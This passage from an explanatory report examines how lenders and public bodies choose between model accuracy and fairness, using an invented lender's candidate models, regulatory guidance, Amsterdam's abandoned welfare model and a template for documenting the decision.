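| 1% of baseline accuracy | M2 |
| 2% of baseline accuracy | M3 |
| One or two percentage points | M3 |
| 5% of baseline accuracy | M4 |

The last row changes if the lender measures KS, as in the original example. Suppose 5,640 of the 10,000 test applicants would repay. M0 then approves 85.8% of the repayers and 18.3% of the defaulters, a difference of 0.675. The difference is 0.650 for M3 and 0.626 for M4, which are 3.7% and 7.3% lower. A 5% limit would then select M3. (These figures use the lender's actual approval line, whereas KS uses whichever cut-off gives the largest difference, so they are approximate.)

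### If the firm ignores the same loss elsewhere

Two participants thought it unjust that firms tolerated performance losses in routine monitoring that they would not accept for the sake of fairness. One, a lawyer who works for a third party, asked why a firm that lets a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining could not accept the same loss to reduce disparate impact. In its final report on Upstart, Relman Colfax similarly argued that an institution may struggle to justify rejecting a drop in performance if it treats equal drops as unimportant in validation or monitoring.

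The inconsistency looks serious when measured in wrong decisions. If the invented lender leaves M0 in place until its accuracy has fallen by 5%, to 79.8%, it accepts 420 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applicants, twice the 210 that M4 adds.

However, when a model does worse on later loans, the loans themselves may be harder to predict, and a fairer model would do worse on them too. If M0 fell by 5% to 79.8% and M4 fell in the same proportion, M4 would be at 77.8%, and a lender using M4 would have both the loss from the later loans and the loss from choosing the fairer model.

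A firm may also tolerate a costly decline because rebuilding the model would be expensive, but choosing M4 over M0 before launch requires no rebuilding. A decline also builds up gradually until the firm retrains the model, whereas M4's lower accuracy lasts for as long as the lender uses it. If M0's accuracy falls steadily by 5% between rebuilds, the average loss is 2.5%. If the lender accepted a permanent loss of that size, or 2.1 points, it could still just choose M4. On the KS figures above, it could choose only M2.

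The argument from consistency is therefore strong against a firm that accepts no loss of performance for a fairer model. A lender that keeps using a model unchanged while its performance slips by several per cent can't plausibly say that losing a tenth of a point would harm the business. The firm has to explain why the two limits differ, but the argument doesn't show that 5% is the right limit for a fairer model.

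Using a firm's own validation limit to decide how much performance it must give up for a fairer model offers some protection against manipulation. A firm could tighten the limit to reject more alternatives, but it would then have to rebuild its own models more often. FinRegLab reports that supporters like this approach because it reflects each firm's circumstances. In their example, a firm that validates its model to within 0.01% of AUC would have to adopt an alternative only if it fell within that range.

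Relman Colfax noted that a lender might also exceed its usual limit on accuracy loss if the benefit to a disadvantaged group were exceptionally large. This would make accuracy budgets less crude by softening their abrupt cut-off.

### Asking a regulator for the number

Some participants wanted the CFPB to end the bargaining by setting a figure. In a letter to the bureau, the National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC, 2022), an advocacy group, asked it only to encourage "reasonable trade-offs" and said that some lenders were already willing to sacrifice performance. NCRC later proposed a figure. As FinRegLab describes the proposal, lenders would have to divide each alternative model's gain in fairness by its loss in performance and adopt models with a ratio of 2.0 or more.

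The ratio is an exchange rate like those described earlier, and it has the same problem with units. If the lender measures the gain in points of gap closed, a minimum ratio of 2.0 means it will give up at most half a point of accuracy for each point. The step from M3 to M4 has a ratio of 2.7 and the step from M4 to M5 has a ratio of 1.7, so the lender would stop at M4. But if it compares each model directly with M0, M5 has a ratio of 3.6 and also qualifies.

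FinRegLab explains the ratio using percentage reductions in disparity, which makes the rule far more demanding. M5 removes 89% of the gap for 4.5 points of accuracy, a ratio of about 20. A ratio of 2.0 would require a lender to give up one point of accuracy to cut an 18-point gap by 2%, or 0.36 points. For the invented lender, that would mean 100 more wrong decisions and about seven more approvals in group B. Regulators are unlikely to want that, so anyone who adopts the ratio needs to define it more carefully.

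Others object to any single number. Some people FinRegLab consulted thought it would ignore differences between lenders' customers and the effect of extra defaults on borrowers. Several experts told National Mortgage News (*In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*) that lenders would try to game prescribed figures. That is likely, but firms can also exploit the lack of a prescribed figure. Participants in the interview study described colleagues who wanted their search to look credible but had little interest in finding anything.

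A fixed rule could also have held back better methods. Some firms used the lack of guidance to experiment with automated searches, which a list of approved techniques written ten years ago would probably have left out. This is a reason for regulators not to prescribe the search method, but a much weaker reason for them to say nothing about the acceptable loss.

### What guidance outside lending supplies

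The main documents on model bias from regulators and standards bodies elsewhere offer procedures but no value for the trade-off parameter.

| Guidance | Who it covers | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's Regulation 10-1-1 | Insurers that use external consumer data | A duty to document, with tests to follow |
| New York's 2024 circular letter on AI | Insurers, in underwriting and pricing | A method, with three questions similar to those in US disparate impact law and a list of suggested measures |
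| Singapore's FEAT principles and Veritas project | Financial firms | A method for measuring a disadvantage and justifying it against the firm's commercial aims |
| NIST's guidance on bias and AI risk | Any organisation, voluntarily | A general method that leaves the tolerance for risk to the organisation |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Any developer, voluntarily | Techniques for treating unwanted bias throughout a model's life |

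Colorado came closest to requiring a specific test. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to keep a documented system for checking whether their data and models could discriminate unfairly by race. They must also remedy any unfair discrimination that the Division's own quantitative tests detect. The Division's 2023 *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* set out such tests for life insurers, covering approvals, premiums and individual variables.

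The Colorado Division of Insurance did not adopt quantitative tests in time for insurers' first reports on them. When life insurers asked what to write about testing in the report due in December 2024, the Division responded with *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, life, car and health insurers may all omit that part of the report until the Division adopts testing rules for their type of insurance. Insurers already have a duty to remedy discrimination that official tests detect, even though the Division has not yet adopted those tests.

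The procedures differ in how much they constrain a firm. If the invented lender only had to document its governance, it could keep M0 and describe the committee that approved it. Under New York's letter, insurers should look for a less discriminatory method that would reasonably meet their needs, so a firm in the lender's position would have to explain why M1 or M2 would not meet its needs. The Veritas method goes further in one respect, because the firm is expected to compare the fairness it could gain with the commercial performance it would lose. This requires looking at something like the trade-off curve, although nobody tells the firm which point on it to choose.

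### Amsterdam's welfare model

Public bodies face the same choice, but elected officials usually make it rather than executives. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for investigation of possible errors or fraud. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* published a joint investigation of the model in 2025, with the city's cooperation.

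In early tests, the model wrongly flagged applicants who were not Dutch nationals or who had a non-Western background more often than others. The city reweighted the training data, and the disparities shrank. But in a 2023 trial on live applications, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, and the city abandoned the project.

One possible reason is that the developers had tuned the correction on past investigations, which covered people whom caseworkers already found suspicious, and new applicants may have differed from them. The disparity measured before launch poorly predicted the disparity in use, and the city learned this only because it ran a pilot and measured the disparity again.

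The case also shows that it matters who decides. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the model throughout. Its members objected to the use of such a system on people like them, and no choice of λ would have resolved that objection. The alderman responsible for welfare made the final decision to stop.

In programmes like this one, a budget can settle the matter before anyone's views on fairness do. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, studied how to choose one risk threshold for everybody when an agency can act on only a limited number of cases. The agency assigns weights to three things:

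loss = α × (share of high-risk cases missed) + β × (share of low-risk cases flagged) + γ × (gap between groups)

The institution finds the threshold with the lowest loss and the lowest threshold that keeps the number of cases within its capacity. It then uses the higher of the two.

Suppose a city receives 2,000 applications and can investigate 200. Under its weights, the best threshold is 0.40, but that would flag 500 people, so the city has to raise the threshold to 0.60 to flag only 200. If the council then increases γ and the best threshold moves to 0.45, the city still has to use 0.60. In Singh and colleagues' experiments on three data sets, capacity determined the threshold in more than 80% of the configurations.

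That share depends on which capacities were tested, and it would be much lower for a lender that approves most applicants. The rule would also miss any threshold above 0.60 that has a lower loss, which might exist because the gap between groups can rise and fall as the threshold moves. Still, it is useful for a committee choosing fairness weights to know that the person who sets the number of investigators may already have made the decision.

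### A record of the decision

Lenders in the interview study often wrote a memo for regulators when they wanted to launch a model with a disparate impact. They described the model, its inputs, its performance and the test results, and stated whether they had found any viable alternatives and, if so, why they had not used them. Several participants thought such documents served mainly to defend decisions already made.

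A more useful record starts before the search, with the limit on lost performance and the name of the person who set it. This is how the invented lender might complete one:

| Entry | The lender's record |
|---|---|
| Measures | Difference in approval rates between groups A and B, and accuracy, both on 10,000 held-out applicants |
| Baseline | M0, built for performance alone |
| Limit, set before the search | At most 0.7 points of accuracy, with 95% confidence |
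| Candidates | M1 to M5 and a retrained model with M0's accuracy and a 14-point gap; how staff trained them, and how many others they discarded |
| Chosen point | M2, with a gap of 12 points and a loss of 0.40 points (95% interval 0.12 to 0.68) |
| Reasons | Smallest gap within the limit, at an expected cost of $360,000 per 10,000 applicants |
| People affected | 120 more approvals in group B, of whom on balance 40 would repay and 80 would default; no change in group A's approval rate |
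| Approval | The executive who decided, the advice of the fair lending and model-risk staff, and any disagreement between them |
| Review | Every 12 months, or sooner if one of the listed events occurs |

Firms are most likely to leave out the entry on people affected. Without it, a reader would see that the gap fell by 6 points but not that most of the extra borrowers would default. An executive who has to sign that entry may prefer the retrained model, which adds 40 repaid loans and 40 defaults.

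The approval entry shows who made the decision and what the fair lending staff advised, since an executive is free to ignore that advice. If the executive had overruled them and kept M0, the record would show it. This makes the decision easier to question later, so some firms will avoid keeping such a record. Similarly, NCRC wrote to the CFPB that lenders that discover a better search method may not use it on an existing model, for fear of being asked why they didn't use it earlier. US lenders also need legal advice on the record's wording, because a stated aim of narrowing a racial gap can become evidence in a disparate treatment claim.

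A small lender can keep the list of candidates short. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi et al., 2025) suggests training one model of each standard type, such as a logistic regression and a random forest, before tuning any of them. The lender then compares the models on two outcomes it cares about, such as access to credit and harm to minority borrowers. This takes far less work than training thousands of models, but it gives only a few widely spaced points on the curve, so the lender could easily miss a model like M2.

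The events that trigger an early review should be ones the lender can observe. It never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, so it can't track accuracy directly, but it can track these:

- The adverse impact ratio on 10,000 new applicants falls below 0.76. If M2's true ratio were still 0.80, this would happen by chance only about one time in 50.
- Defaults among approved borrowers exceed the forecast by more than a tenth.
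- Group B's share of applicants, now 20%, falls below 15% or rises above 25%.
- The lender enters a new market, changes its advertising or starts offering a different kind of loan.
- A court or agency changes the rules that apply to the loans, for example by restoring the effects test to Regulation B or striking down New Jersey's rule.

The lender should write down in advance what happens after each event. If the ratio falls, staff need to repeat the search on recent applicants, because the whole curve may have moved and M2 may no longer be on it. If only the law changes, the measurements are still valid, and the lender can apply the new limit to the same candidate models. To do this, it must have kept the models it rejected and the data needed to test them.
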